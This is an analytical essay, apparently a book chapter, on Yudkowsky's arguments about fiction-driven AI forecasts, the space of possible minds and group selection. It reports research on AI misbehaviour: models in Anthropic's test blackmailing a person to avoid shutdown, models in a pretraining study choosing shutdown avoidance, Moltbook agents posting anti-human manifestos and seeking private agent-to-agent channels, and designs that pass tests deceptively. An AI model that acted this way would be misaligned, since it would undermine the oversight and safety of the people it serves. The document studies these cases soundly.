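Some people expected a machine rebellion because they had seen one in a film. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a blog post of 16 October 2007, Yudkowsky wrote that he often tried to introduce people to advanced AI, and that more than half the time the first thing he heard was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He had already complained in 2001 that Hollywood had trained people to worry about "exactly the wrong things". People who picture AIs as enslaved humans think about how to keep them enslaved. Those who picture allies worry about betrayal, and those who picture friends wonder whether the friendship will last. These worries are sensible when they concern another person, but applied to an AI they lead to layers of safeguards against events that would happen only long after its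 goals had gone wrong.

Yudkowsky traced the films' plots to human instincts. He argued that drama needs conflict, and that the most visibly dramatic conflict is between two human wills, so stories about AI tend to be about such a clash. His 2001 text lists the clichés that result, many of which treat the AI as an emotionally repressed human. A film AI that starts to feel something refuses to admit it. A good AI that turns evil instantly acquires every negative emotion, but an evil AI that turns good gradually acquires the full set of human emotions. An AI that has shown no reaction to thousands of deaths feels remorse when it kills its creator.

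In the 2006 draft of his later chapter, Yudkowsky used Agent Smith from *The Matrix* as an example. Smith, a program that looks like a man, seems entirely calm until he interrogates the human Morpheus. He then vents his disgust with humanity, and his face shows the expression of disgust found in every known human culture. A program would not have the evolved machinery behind that expression.

A storyteller can make this mistake without having a theory of other minds. Yudkowsky compared it to old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked what a giant insect finds attractive, because the woman seemed attractive in herself. If somebody objects, the artist can invent a justification, such as that the aliens would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it, but an insect that likes hard shells has no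 reason to want that change.

### Malicious wishes and misunderstood ones

In many stories about rogue AI, the machine takes an order literally. Yudkowsky connected these stories to much older tales about djinns and contracts with the Devil, and distinguished two versions. In the diabolic version, the wish-granter resents taking orders but has to obey their wording, so it chooses an interpretation that suits its own wishes. Someone who asks for renewed youth becomes an infant, and someone who asks for a long life becomes a Galápagos tortoise. In the golemic version, the servant is a golem, an artificial creature, and it misunderstands its instructions without malice. It digs a ditch ten miles long, or polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper.

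He also described the difference using a space of every possible interpretation of a wish. Interpretations that fulfil both the letter and the spirit of the wish lie close together in the middle, and those that fulfil only the letter lie around the edge. A diabolic servant's own desires push it towards the edge. A golemic servant cannot tell better interpretations from worse ones as a human would, so it picks a poor one more or less at random.

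The diabolic plot requires a machine that already has desires and resents being commanded, which Yudkowsky ruled out with his evolutionary account of resentment. The golemic plot requires neither desires nor resentment, and EURISKO's credit-taking rule is a mild real example of it, since the rule involved no malice towards the researchers.

Yudkowsky thought that far too much of the debate about Friendly AI consisted of wording wishes ever more carefully. People who decide to cross a street don't worry that they will misinterpret their own decision and pave the street over, or cross it for the rest of their lives. A mind can be trusted to interpret the wishes it forms itself. He therefore wanted the AI to form the same wishes as its makers, so that they would not have to give it orders. Sceptics described an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and converts the Solar System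 into computing hardware. He replied that this story is alarming only because everybody who hears it knows that the result is unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood that judgement might need no special wording. An AI could still know exactly what people object to without caring, and he intended the shared wishes to make it care.

He conceded that some of the better speculations avoid the anthropomorphic mistake. They give the AI an unforeseen nonhuman tendency, or they describe a wish that is fulfilled in spirit as well as letter but has unexpected consequences.

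### How a story enters a forecast

Yudkowsky first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. In a 2007 post, he explained how a film can distort a forecast even if nobody believes the film. People who had watched the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. But when he asked people to suppose that somebody built a very smart AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. They treated the film as a historical case, which would make it reasonable to ask whether the same thing will happen again, but a scriptwriter made up the plot.

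People also form categories from fiction, much as someone who has seen three zebras forms expectations about the next one. After seeing three Borg, the cold and uncompassionate cyborgs of *Star Trek*, a viewer may expect a brain-computer interface to make anyone cold. Yudkowsky called this a stereotype based on "literally zero evidence", and admitted to a similar mistake. In a discussion of such interfaces, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has the most advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

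His other argument concerns detail. A forecaster can divide belief among several possibilities, but a novelist has to choose one hero, one weapon and one ending. Adding a detail B to a forecast A can never make it more probable, because

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

A plot with ten details, each with an even chance given the ones before it, is as unlikely as the full set of ten genes. A short label such as "the *Matrix* scenario" obscures how unlikely the plot is by making all the details seem like a single possibility.

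Yudkowsky measured the evidence a prediction needs in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely candidates. He treated the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition, which makes it one candidate among 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. After 98 bits, four candidates remain and the capsules have one chance in four. Nine more bits, each doubling the odds in their favour, would raise the probability above 99 per cent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find a possibility that deserves attention, and someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that work. The figure of 100 bits is an illustration, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

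Filmmakers also choose scenarios for their entertainment value rather than their probability. The post quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom said this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors, but it would not be much fun to watch. Yudkowsky added that *The Matrix* draws attention to who would win a war between humans and machines, and away from the variety of minds that people might build.

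### The case for fiction

A defender of science fiction can reply that nobody claims the stories are true. Yudkowsky stated this defence before rejecting it. On this view, science fiction is an author's attempt to visualise the future, and we may as well use the thinking that somebody has already done. A novelist has to work out how one event leads to another, and may notice a possibility that a more abstract analysis misses. The reader can then look for real evidence elsewhere. The defence depends on the distinction that Wei Dai later used as the title of a LessWrong post, *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*.

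Yudkowsky also drew insight from fiction. His example of the golem's ditch and dishes comes from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, and he ended his discussion of wishes with a long passage from the same book in which a golem comes to own itself. The passage contrasts "Thou Shalt Not" with "I Will Not", which is close to the contrast he wanted between an AI that obeys and an AI that shares its makers' wishes. In the 2007 post, he allowed that Vinge's choices could count as some evidence if they reflected Vinge's best forecast.

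Yudkowsky's best answer to the defence is the argument about bits. If finding the right possibility takes most of the work, it matters a great deal who chooses the possibilities, and film-makers choose them to entertain. This is a good reason not to start from one famous film, but a weaker objection to reading widely, taking an idea about how something might go wrong, and discarding the plot around it. Yudkowsky cited no experiment on whether films make people worse at forecasting AI. He relied on the more general finding that a glimpse of a single word can influence people's estimates of probability.

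### Scoring the 2001 list

The list of clichés begins with the idea that all AIs, "no matter how primitive", understand natural language. Yudkowsky added that film AIs can disastrously misinterpret their mission but never need help with spoken English. On this point the films were closer to the truth than he was. Language models learned to handle ordinary English early, and even small models much weaker than the best ones can answer a question in plain words. The scriptwriters were probably right by luck, since a machine that cannot talk is hard to put in a scene.

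He was right to mock the film AI that knows nothing about tears or laughter, always asks about them and never understands the explanation. Human writing is full of such explanations, and language models learn from it. Current systems don't seem especially repressed either. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) describes AI agents that display "existential distress" when they write about their own condition, and suggests that this comes from using language learned entirely from human experience.

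Two of the clichés are that film AIs give arithmetical results to far too many decimal places, and that they think at human speed unless given a stereotypically intellectual task. Yudkowsky was right about both. A language model usually rounds numbers much as people do, and it can write about grief as quickly as about calculus.

He thought two other clichés were fairly realistic. One was that a spaceship's AI could beat any crew member at chess, a safe judgement after the computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The other was that a newborn AI could take over the entire global computer network in five minutes, because humans are so bad at network security. No AI has done this, but his low opinion of human security has proved more accurate.

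### The manifesto on Moltbook

Another cliché on the list is that an evil AI feels the need to justify itself to humans in speeches. Yudkowsky wrote that only "Evil Hollywood AIs" do this, and he guaranteed that even an AI that tried to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about how humans had had their time but were now as obsolete as the dinosaur.

Twenty-five years later, a speech of this kind appeared under the name of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for somebody. Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and within days an agent called "evil" had posted a manifesto titled "Total Purge". The Standard's *AI social network Moltbook hosts 15m bots* quotes the manifesto's complaint that humans had used AIs as slaves, and the Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quotes the line "The age of humans is a nightmare that we will end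 now."

It is hard to know who wrote such posts. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents. A security flaw had also let outsiders pose as any agent on the site. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out, as Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reports, that owners could legitimately choose their agents' topics and even the wording of their posts.

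Some of the most alarming material was clearly linked to people with something to sell. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Alexander's *Moltbook*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described an agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents. Its human user had built the app it favored, so Alexander suspected that the agent was more overly loyal than rebellious, and perhaps under some direct human control.

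Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software behind most agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting the agent. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length, and classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 per cent as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. One set of 118 identical posts with the slogan "No more humans" came entirely from accounts with very irregular timing.

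The evidence about anti-human manifestos in general is less clear than Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The first agent to post anti-human content scored 0.881, in the ambiguous middle range. Li relied more on a fall in such content from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents, but a fashion can also fade in a few days. Li's two accounts of the restart also conflict, with human-operated agents returning first in one and autonomous agents in the other. Human prompting probably explains many of the manifestos, but the timing data do not establish this.

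Hostility was also a small part of what agents wrote. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that pro-human sentiment outnumbered anti-human sentiment by 21 to 1 across 137,485 posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classes 12.88 per cent of posts as manipulative rhetoric, but this category includes flattery and appeals to fear along with anti-human messages, so it does not measure hostility to humans.

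An agent could have written the manifesto without much help. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that language models have learned from Reddit posts and have learned the science fiction about AI very well. An agent told to post something will therefore produce a Reddit comment full of AI tropes. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that any version of Moltbook would probably include a "destroy-all-humans manifesto", given how much people love stories about robots taking over.

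Yudkowsky's prediction concerned an AI that was really trying to kill everyone. The manifesto is only a speech, so it doesn't refute the prediction, but it does show why he should not have guaranteed it. He assumed that a machine would need our evolved political instincts to produce such a speech. However, a machine that learns from human writing can imitate one, and it might well do so if it ever attacked people.

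A test at the AI company Anthropic gives a clearer example of self-justification, because the researchers knew that a model was writing. In a fictional scenario, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests learns that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which chose blackmail often wrote out a justification first. In the paper's example, the model calls blackmail "an ethical gray area" and argues that it could not serve American interests after being shut down. The model wrote this in private reasoning rather than in a speech to humanity, and the researchers had designed the situation to make blackmail tempting, but nobody told the model to justify a harmful act.

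### Stories as a cause

If a model behaves like a film villain because its training text describes film villains, changing that text should change its behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a small language model. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including evil AI systems and characters such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9 per cent of the text. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other. They imitated many kinds of writing, from research papers to film plot summaries.

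The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. One of the actions, such as avoiding shutdown, was harmful but useful for many goals. In a question based on *AI 2027*, a text about future AI systems, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of harmful choices. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

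| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most AI discussion | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, which carried over to questions the documents did not cover. This table gives weaker evidence that bad examples do harm. Harmful choices rose from 45 to 51 per cent, where random guessing would give 50 per cent, and the rise did not carry over. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only in the last 1 per cent of training, harmful choices rose well above chance, to about 73 per cent on the first set and 68 per cent on the second.

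All four models then had the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time on the first set, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model given text about bad AIs throughout its training also chose it less often than the ordinary model, at 21 per cent. Text about bad AIs therefore doesn't simply make a model behave badly, and later training may even make use of what the model learned from it.

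The filtering result cannot show that fiction in particular is to blame, because the filter removed technical discussion of AI along with the stories. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction alone, including public-domain stories rewritten with a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories were much less effective than the more direct documents. The researchers suggested that too much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or that their small models could not apply a lesson from an everyday story to a high-stakes choice.

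Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories in larger models from Anthropic's Claude family. They suspected that Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it had learned AI characters usually do, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They therefore generated stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Training on about 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail.

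In a further experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories in which the AI shows good "mental health", for example by staying calm in a difficult conversation. This reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with using their other documents alone. A large collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers are not sure which features of the stories matter. They also did not test their suspicion about science fiction by training a model without it, so the evidence that good stories help is stronger than the evidence that films caused the problem.

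These experiments give forecasters a reason to care about films, one that Yudkowsky did not consider in 2007. Forecasters can usefully ask which stories a language model learned from, how common those stories were, and how later training changed their influence. They can answer these questions by examining and testing the model, whether or not the scriptwriter had any insight into machines. As Yudkowsky argued, *The Terminator* is still no evidence about machines that never learned from plots, such as a chess program or an AI with goals that programmers wrote by hand.

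## The space of possible minds

People who asked Yudkowsky about AI usually wanted to know what AIs would be like and what they would do. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a blog post of 25 June 2008, he called this a trick question. People who ask it assume that AIs form a natural class, a group whose members are so alike that knowing some of them tells you about the rest. Humans are such a class because they share one brain architecture. He thought the term "AI" was about as informative as a word for everything that isn't a duck, because it covers any mind that somebody might build.

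In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a map that puts all humans in a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life. The rest of the map is minds in general. The map in the blog post has a different middle region, which contains minds smarter than ours that we would still recognise as people, and then whatever those minds might grow into. Both maps are inside a larger space of what he called optimisation processes, which includes natural selection because it builds complicated machinery without having a mind.

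Yudkowsky again used biology to explain why he expected AIs to differ so much. Once many genes depend on an older gene, almost any mutation in the older one breaks something, so it stops changing. Many of the genes that lay out an embryo's body are the same in humans and fruit flies, and a mutation in one of them can produce a fly embryo without a head. ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine found in animals, plants and bacteria, has hardly changed in two billion years. AI designs have no common ancestor to keep their parts alike in this way, so two of them might be less similar to each other "than you are to a petunia".

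Phil Goetz, who commented on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought that comparing humans with petunias was an invalid argument for it. Both have ATP synthase, but the same building blocks can make very different things. Every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play. Goetz was right about the comparison, because a forecaster needs likeness in behaviour, and sharing an enzyme with a plant doesn't help you predict it. The map of possible minds doesn't depend on that comparison, though. Its human circle is small because complex adaptations have to be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species, as the 1-in-1,024 calculation shows, and that reasoning puts no limit on machines.

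The philosopher Aaron Sloman described such a space before either text, in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). As Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman expected the space to have many discontinuities, and rejected both a sharp line between things with minds and things without them and a smooth continuum from one to the other. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do, then explain the differences by the properties of virtual machines, meaning machines defined by their software rather than their hardware. Sloman was interested in the structure of the space, whereas Yudkowsky's argument relied mostly on its size.

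### Two to the trillionth power

Yudkowsky illustrated the size of the space by considering only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are roughly 2 to the trillionth power such specifications, a number with about 301 billion digits. A single exception would disprove a claim that all minds do something or that no minds do, and each of these possible minds could be that exception. Yudkowsky therefore advised against making either kind of claim.

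The post doesn't spell out the probability, but it is easy to do. Suppose that each of N minds has a small chance p of being an exception to some rule, independently of the others. Then

P(no exceptions) = (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

With N this large, p could be one in a number with a billion zeros and an exception would still be practically certain.

However, the counting argument works only if p is above zero. One commenter on the post pointed out that no mind of this size can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so there are no exceptions even among 2 to the trillionth power candidates. The commenter thought the counting argument worked for a property that corresponds to a particular bit in the specification, but not for higher-level properties.

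Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had qualified his claim, writing that somewhere in the space there is a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property". This qualification deals with Turing's case but leaves the argument much weaker against a determined opponent. Someone who believes that real intelligence requires a concern for others will consider an intelligent mind without it inconsistent, like a round square. Refuting that belief requires an argument about what intelligence involves, which counting specifications doesn't provide.

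The huge number also exaggerates how varied the minds are. Yampolskiy treats minds as programs and proves that there are infinitely many of them. One can copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change the copy's favourite number to N + 1, or lengthen the delay after each step of computation by a nanosecond, and repeat either change forever. The proof is valid, but nobody forecasting AI would care about the differences between these minds. Counting specifications gives a difference in favourite number the same weight as the difference between a saint and a murderer. The trillion bits add little except vividness to Yudkowsky's argument, which needed only the claim that very different minds are possible.

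Used with this restraint, the argument counts against both expectations Yudkowsky was attacking. "Any intelligent machine will resent its makers" and "any intelligent machine will be kind" are claims about all minds, and neither becomes likely just because the person making it can't imagine an exception. The argument counts equally against some of Yudkowsky's own early statements. When he guaranteed in 2001 that no real AI would make villainous speeches, he was generalising about a very large part of the space of possible minds.

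Yudkowsky thought people arrived at claims about all possible minds in two main ways. Some consulted their own brains. Others imagined a mind doing something, thought of reasons they wouldn't do it themselves, and concluded that no such mind could exist, as if a ghost in the machine would read its source code and reject it. He had also met people who defended their claim by defining anything that behaved differently as too stupid to count as a mind.

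### The bug-eyed monster

The bug-eyed alien on magazine covers, an example Bostrom reused in 2012, illustrates what Yudkowsky called the mind projection fallacy, a name he took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The fallacy is mistaking a state of your own mind for a property of the thing you are thinking about. The artist treated the attractiveness of the woman on the cover as a property of the woman, when it was a response in the artist's own mind. Similarly, people who call a phenomenon mysterious are reporting their own ignorance, but they sound as if they are describing the phenomenon.

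Yudkowsky called the artist's defence, that the aliens would re-engineer themselves to like soft skin, a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The artist no longer assumes that the alien starts out with human desires, but assumes that it would choose to adopt them. The alien can only judge that change by the desires it already has, so it would need to start with a human standard for which desires are good to have.

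The same test applies to any long argument that a machine will reason its way to a human motive. At each step where the machine makes a choice, the reader has to ask what would make this particular machine choose that way. Yudkowsky warned that every step is another opportunity to introduce the error.

Yudkowsky wrote that if self-inspection produced the first image of the monster and the woman, later argument cannot change the fact that anthropomorphism caused the belief. He was right about the cause, but the later argument could still be sound. He accepted this in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, a November 2007 post, where he wrote that one should be able to weigh an answer neutrally even if a lunatic suggested it. But he doubted that people manage this once they have picked an answer because it appeals to them.

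### Foxes that hold back

Yudkowsky's 2007 post is about professional biologists who, by his account, did this. Vero Wynne-Edwards and others believed that predators restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky thought they had started with a pleasing picture of nature in balance and then looked for a mechanism that would produce it. They found group selection, in which whole groups of animals survive or die out depending on how their members behave.

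Barry Sinervo's lecture notes *Levels of Selection* (1997) present Wynne-Edwards's argument that a group whose members limit their breeding will not exhaust its food supply, so it is less likely to die out than a group that breeds freely. They also give the reply from George Williams and other critics that a cheat can always invade such a group. An animal that ignores the restraint has more offspring than its neighbours, and soon most of the group descends from cheats. Groups also die out much more slowly than individuals reproduce, so selection between groups has little time to counter the spread of cheats.

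Yudkowsky stated the condition for restraint to spread as an inequality:

C/B < F_ST

Here C is how much restraint harms the animal that practises it, B is how much it benefits the animal's neighbours, and F_ST is the average relatedness between the animal and a neighbour who benefits. The difficulty for foxes is that the rabbits spared by restrained foxes also feed the cubs of greedy foxes, and there are more of those cubs.

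He gave figures from a simulation in which altruism reduces an individual's fitness by 3 per cent and a purely altruistic group is twice as fit as a purely selfish one. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of all members that die. Here altruists and egoists both persist. If the groups have 50 members instead, or if the reduction in fitness is 6 per cent, selfishness takes over completely. If the reduction is more than 10 per cent, groups can have only about five members.

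Group selection requires demanding conditions, but something like it occurs in nature. Sinervo describes a gene variant in mice that gets into 85 to 95 per cent of the sperm of a male with one copy, but makes a male with two copies sterile. Richard Lewontin calculated that it should reach a frequency of 0.70, but its frequency in wild populations was 0.36. Mice live in small groups, usually with two males, and a group dies out if both are sterile, which keeps removing the variant. The case for restraint in predators is weaker. In *Multilevel selection*, Goodnight (2005), whose own experiments support group selection, counted Wynne-Edwards's account of how populations regulate themselves among the "dismal failures" of that approach.

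### Wade's flour beetles

In a 1976 laboratory experiment, the biologist Michael Wade created strong group selection in populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Every 37 days he chose which populations would found the next ones. In one treatment he chose those with the most adults, and in another those with the fewest. By the ninth round, populations in the first treatment averaged 178 adults and those in the second averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Wade also kept control populations in which only selection between individuals operated, and these fell from more than 200 adults to about 50 even though nobody was choosing small populations.

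Yudkowsky wrote that when beetles were selected for small populations, the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than restrain their breeding. He considered this the obvious result of such selection, and thought that a neutral observer would have predicted cannibalism long before restraint.

On average, adults in the populations that Wade selected for small size ate eggs and larvae at a *lower* rate than the controls did. But these populations differed widely, and five of the nine traits that Wade measured varied significantly among them. Some populations were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade explained that there are many ways to achieve a low population size. He doesn't seem to have reported any preference for female larvae. Goldsby and colleagues also write that cannibalism was higher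 where experimenters favoured small groups, but in the 1976 measurements this was true of only some populations.

Laying fewer eggs is close to what the group selectionists had predicted, so Yudkowsky's "of course" was wrong. It still differs from the restraint Wynne-Edwards had in mind, because Wade selected populations for being small, whatever the cause, and not for leaving food uneaten. The general lesson still holds, since a forecaster who considered only restrained breeding would have missed the cannibalism. The actual result illustrates the map of possible minds better than Yudkowsky's version does, because Wade applied one criterion to one species and got several different solutions. A forecaster who confidently predicted cannibalism in every population would also have been wrong.

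This does not make the idea of group selection wrong in general. Goodnight lists a dozen laboratory studies, on beetles, rats, chickens, plants and microbes, all of which found a significant response to group selection. The responses were larger than classical models had led biologists to expect.

### Possible and probable

A map of possible minds shows that an AI could have almost no human motives or all of them, but not how likely either is. Forecasting which kind people will build also requires knowing how they choose, and they don't choose at random. A commenter on the 2008 post already asked Yudkowsky whether AIs of human origin could come from every part of the map.

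The point came up again on LessWrong in June 2012, when MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, reopened the post for discussion. A commenter called stcredzero contrasted the practically boundless set of possible AIs with the limited set that a few tens of thousands of researchers might produce in the near future, though those few might still differ greatly from one another. Another commenter had argued that simulated beings who suffer torture are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so without some estimate of the odds there was no reason to worry about them in particular. wedrifid replied that the odds were "almost entirely unrelated" to the share of the space that such programs occupy, because somebody might create one deliberately, or might aim for a Friendly AI and miss by a comparatively tiny error.

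Wedrifid's reply matters because the sampling objection, which people usually raise to make AI seem less alarming, can also make it seem more alarming. If builders aim at one small region of mind space, designs just outside that region become likely, however rare they are in the whole space, and some of them could be terrible.

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope raised the objection in a March 2023 LessWrong post, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, after Yudkowsky again described humans as occupying a tiny corner of the space of minds. Pope answered that forecasters should look at the learning processes able to build a powerful mind under real conditions, which are a far smaller set than the possible minds. He added that the brain and current AI systems work on similar principles, since both learn mostly by predicting what they will observe next and less from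 reward.

An invented example shows how much depends on the method of choosing a design. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs, of which 10 care about human welfare and 990 are indifferent to it. Builders who pick at random will almost certainly get an indifferent one. Now suppose instead that they test every design and pick one that passes, and that all 10 caring designs pass.

| How builders choose | Caring designs left | Indifferent designs left | Chance of picking a caring one |
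|---|---|---|---|
| At random, without a test | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After a test that 1 in 1,000 indifferent designs pass | 10 | about 1 | 91% |
| After a test that half of indifferent designs pass | 10 | 495 | 2% |

The space of possible minds is the same in every row. A good test reverses the forecast, but a test that many indifferent designs can pass by behaving well until it ends hardly changes it. An optimist who says that builders choose carefully therefore also has to say how closely the designs they choose match what they want.

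Poultry breeding provides a real case of this. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes how William Muir of Purdue University bred caged hens for egg production in two ways. When he bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because those hens had done well by attacking their cage-mates. After six generations, the birds plucked and killed one another. When he bred from every hen in the most productive cages, the resulting hens were peaceful and production rose by 160 per cent. Muir wanted more eggs both times, but a slightly different selection rule produced hens that behaved differently.

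Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. In 2008 he warned against generalising over all minds, and concluded that people should discuss what a mind does as a causal result of how it is made. He is more explicit in the chapter, where he observes that nobody can predict whether an arbitrary program performs even simple multiplication, yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably because they deliberately use designs they understand. Civil engineers likewise don't have to predict whether any random structure would hold 30 tons, because they only have to design one bridge that will. Friendly AI was an attempt to choose a good design from the space of possible minds.

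Yudkowsky overreached in one sentence of the chapter, where he wrote that the "enormous space of possibilities" "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". The size of the space only means that nobody should assume human motives without giving a reason. Showing that a method of building AI copies motives from humans would provide that reason, however many other minds are possible. The real disagreement between Yudkowsky and Pope is about how far present training methods narrow the range of possible minds, and towards which kinds. Yampolskiy noted that minds designed by human engineers fill only a tiny region of the space, but found an "incredible richness and diversity of designs" even there. He wrote that before language models, when AI researchers had not yet settled so heavily on one family of designs.

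### Do separately trained networks converge?

If networks with different designs and training data came to resemble one another, that would be evidence that the reachable part of the space of possible minds is small. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that something like this is happening. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to images and sentences.

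One way to measure this uses captioned pictures. For each picture, the method lists the ten others with the nearest representations in a vision network, and the ten captions nearest to its own in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, so it is 1 if they always match and close to 0 for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched vision models more closely, although the language models had learned from text alone. The highest scores were only about 0.16, so on average the lists shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. The researchers left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much still to explain.

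They also cautioned that AI researchers tend to build systems that imitate human abilities, using much the same hardware and methods. This bears on the sampling objection because some of the convergence may come from the builders' habits. It would then help predict what the next network from a similar laboratory will be like, but it would be poor evidence about minds in general.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that common similarity scores rise as networks get wider or deeper, even when agreement does not. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the one the same networks get when the inputs are randomly mismatched. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations then disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained, including between vision and language. Some convergence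 therefore seems real, but it is more local than the original hypothesis suggested.

Even complete convergence would be about how networks represent the world, and a representation is not a goal. Suppose that two agents have exactly the same beliefs about what each action leads to, and that each chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome),

where U is how much the agent wants an outcome. Give one agent U and the other −U. They agree about every fact and every probability, and whatever one of them most wants to do, the other most wants to avoid. Two chess players who see a position in just the same way are in this situation. A torturer and a nurse may have equally accurate ideas of pain.

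Goetz's complaint about the petunia applies here too, because different things can be built from the same building blocks. A network needs some representation of kindness and of resentment to predict what people will write, but it can have both without being motivated by either. Convergence still gives Pope's argument some support. If capable networks reliably form a concept of human welfare that resembles ours, developers don't have to create the concept from scratch, and training has something to attach a goal to. Comparing representations can't show whether training does attach a goal to it.

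## The giant cheesecake fallacy and the case of self-preservation

Some forecasts about AI leave out motives. Yudkowsky (2006) made up an example for the draft of his chapter. Someone observes that the size of the cheesecake you can make depends on your intelligence. They conclude that because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. In a longer version, which LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* reproduces, the speaker also cites Moore's Law and the falling price of computing power. In both versions, the speaker infers what will happen from what a machine could do, without asking whether it would want to do it. Yudkowsky named this mistake the giant cheesecake fallacy.

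Cheesecake had already appeared in the 2001 text, where a 200-foot one was Yudkowsky's example of a really odd goal that an AI might have. By 2006 it had become something a machine could make but had no known reason to make. The argument has this form:

1. A superintelligence will be able to fill the future with giant cheesecakes.
2. It will want to.
3. Therefore the future will be full of giant cheesecakes.

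The forecaster omits the second line. The omission is obvious with cheesecake because hardly any human would want a giant cheesecake either, but it is much harder to notice when a powerful human might well choose to do what the machine could do. Yudkowsky gave a fearful example and a hopeful one, with the missing step in brackets. In the first, a powerful AI could overwhelm human resistance and wipe us out [and would decide to], so we should not build it. In the second, a powerful AI could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives [and would decide to], so we should build it.

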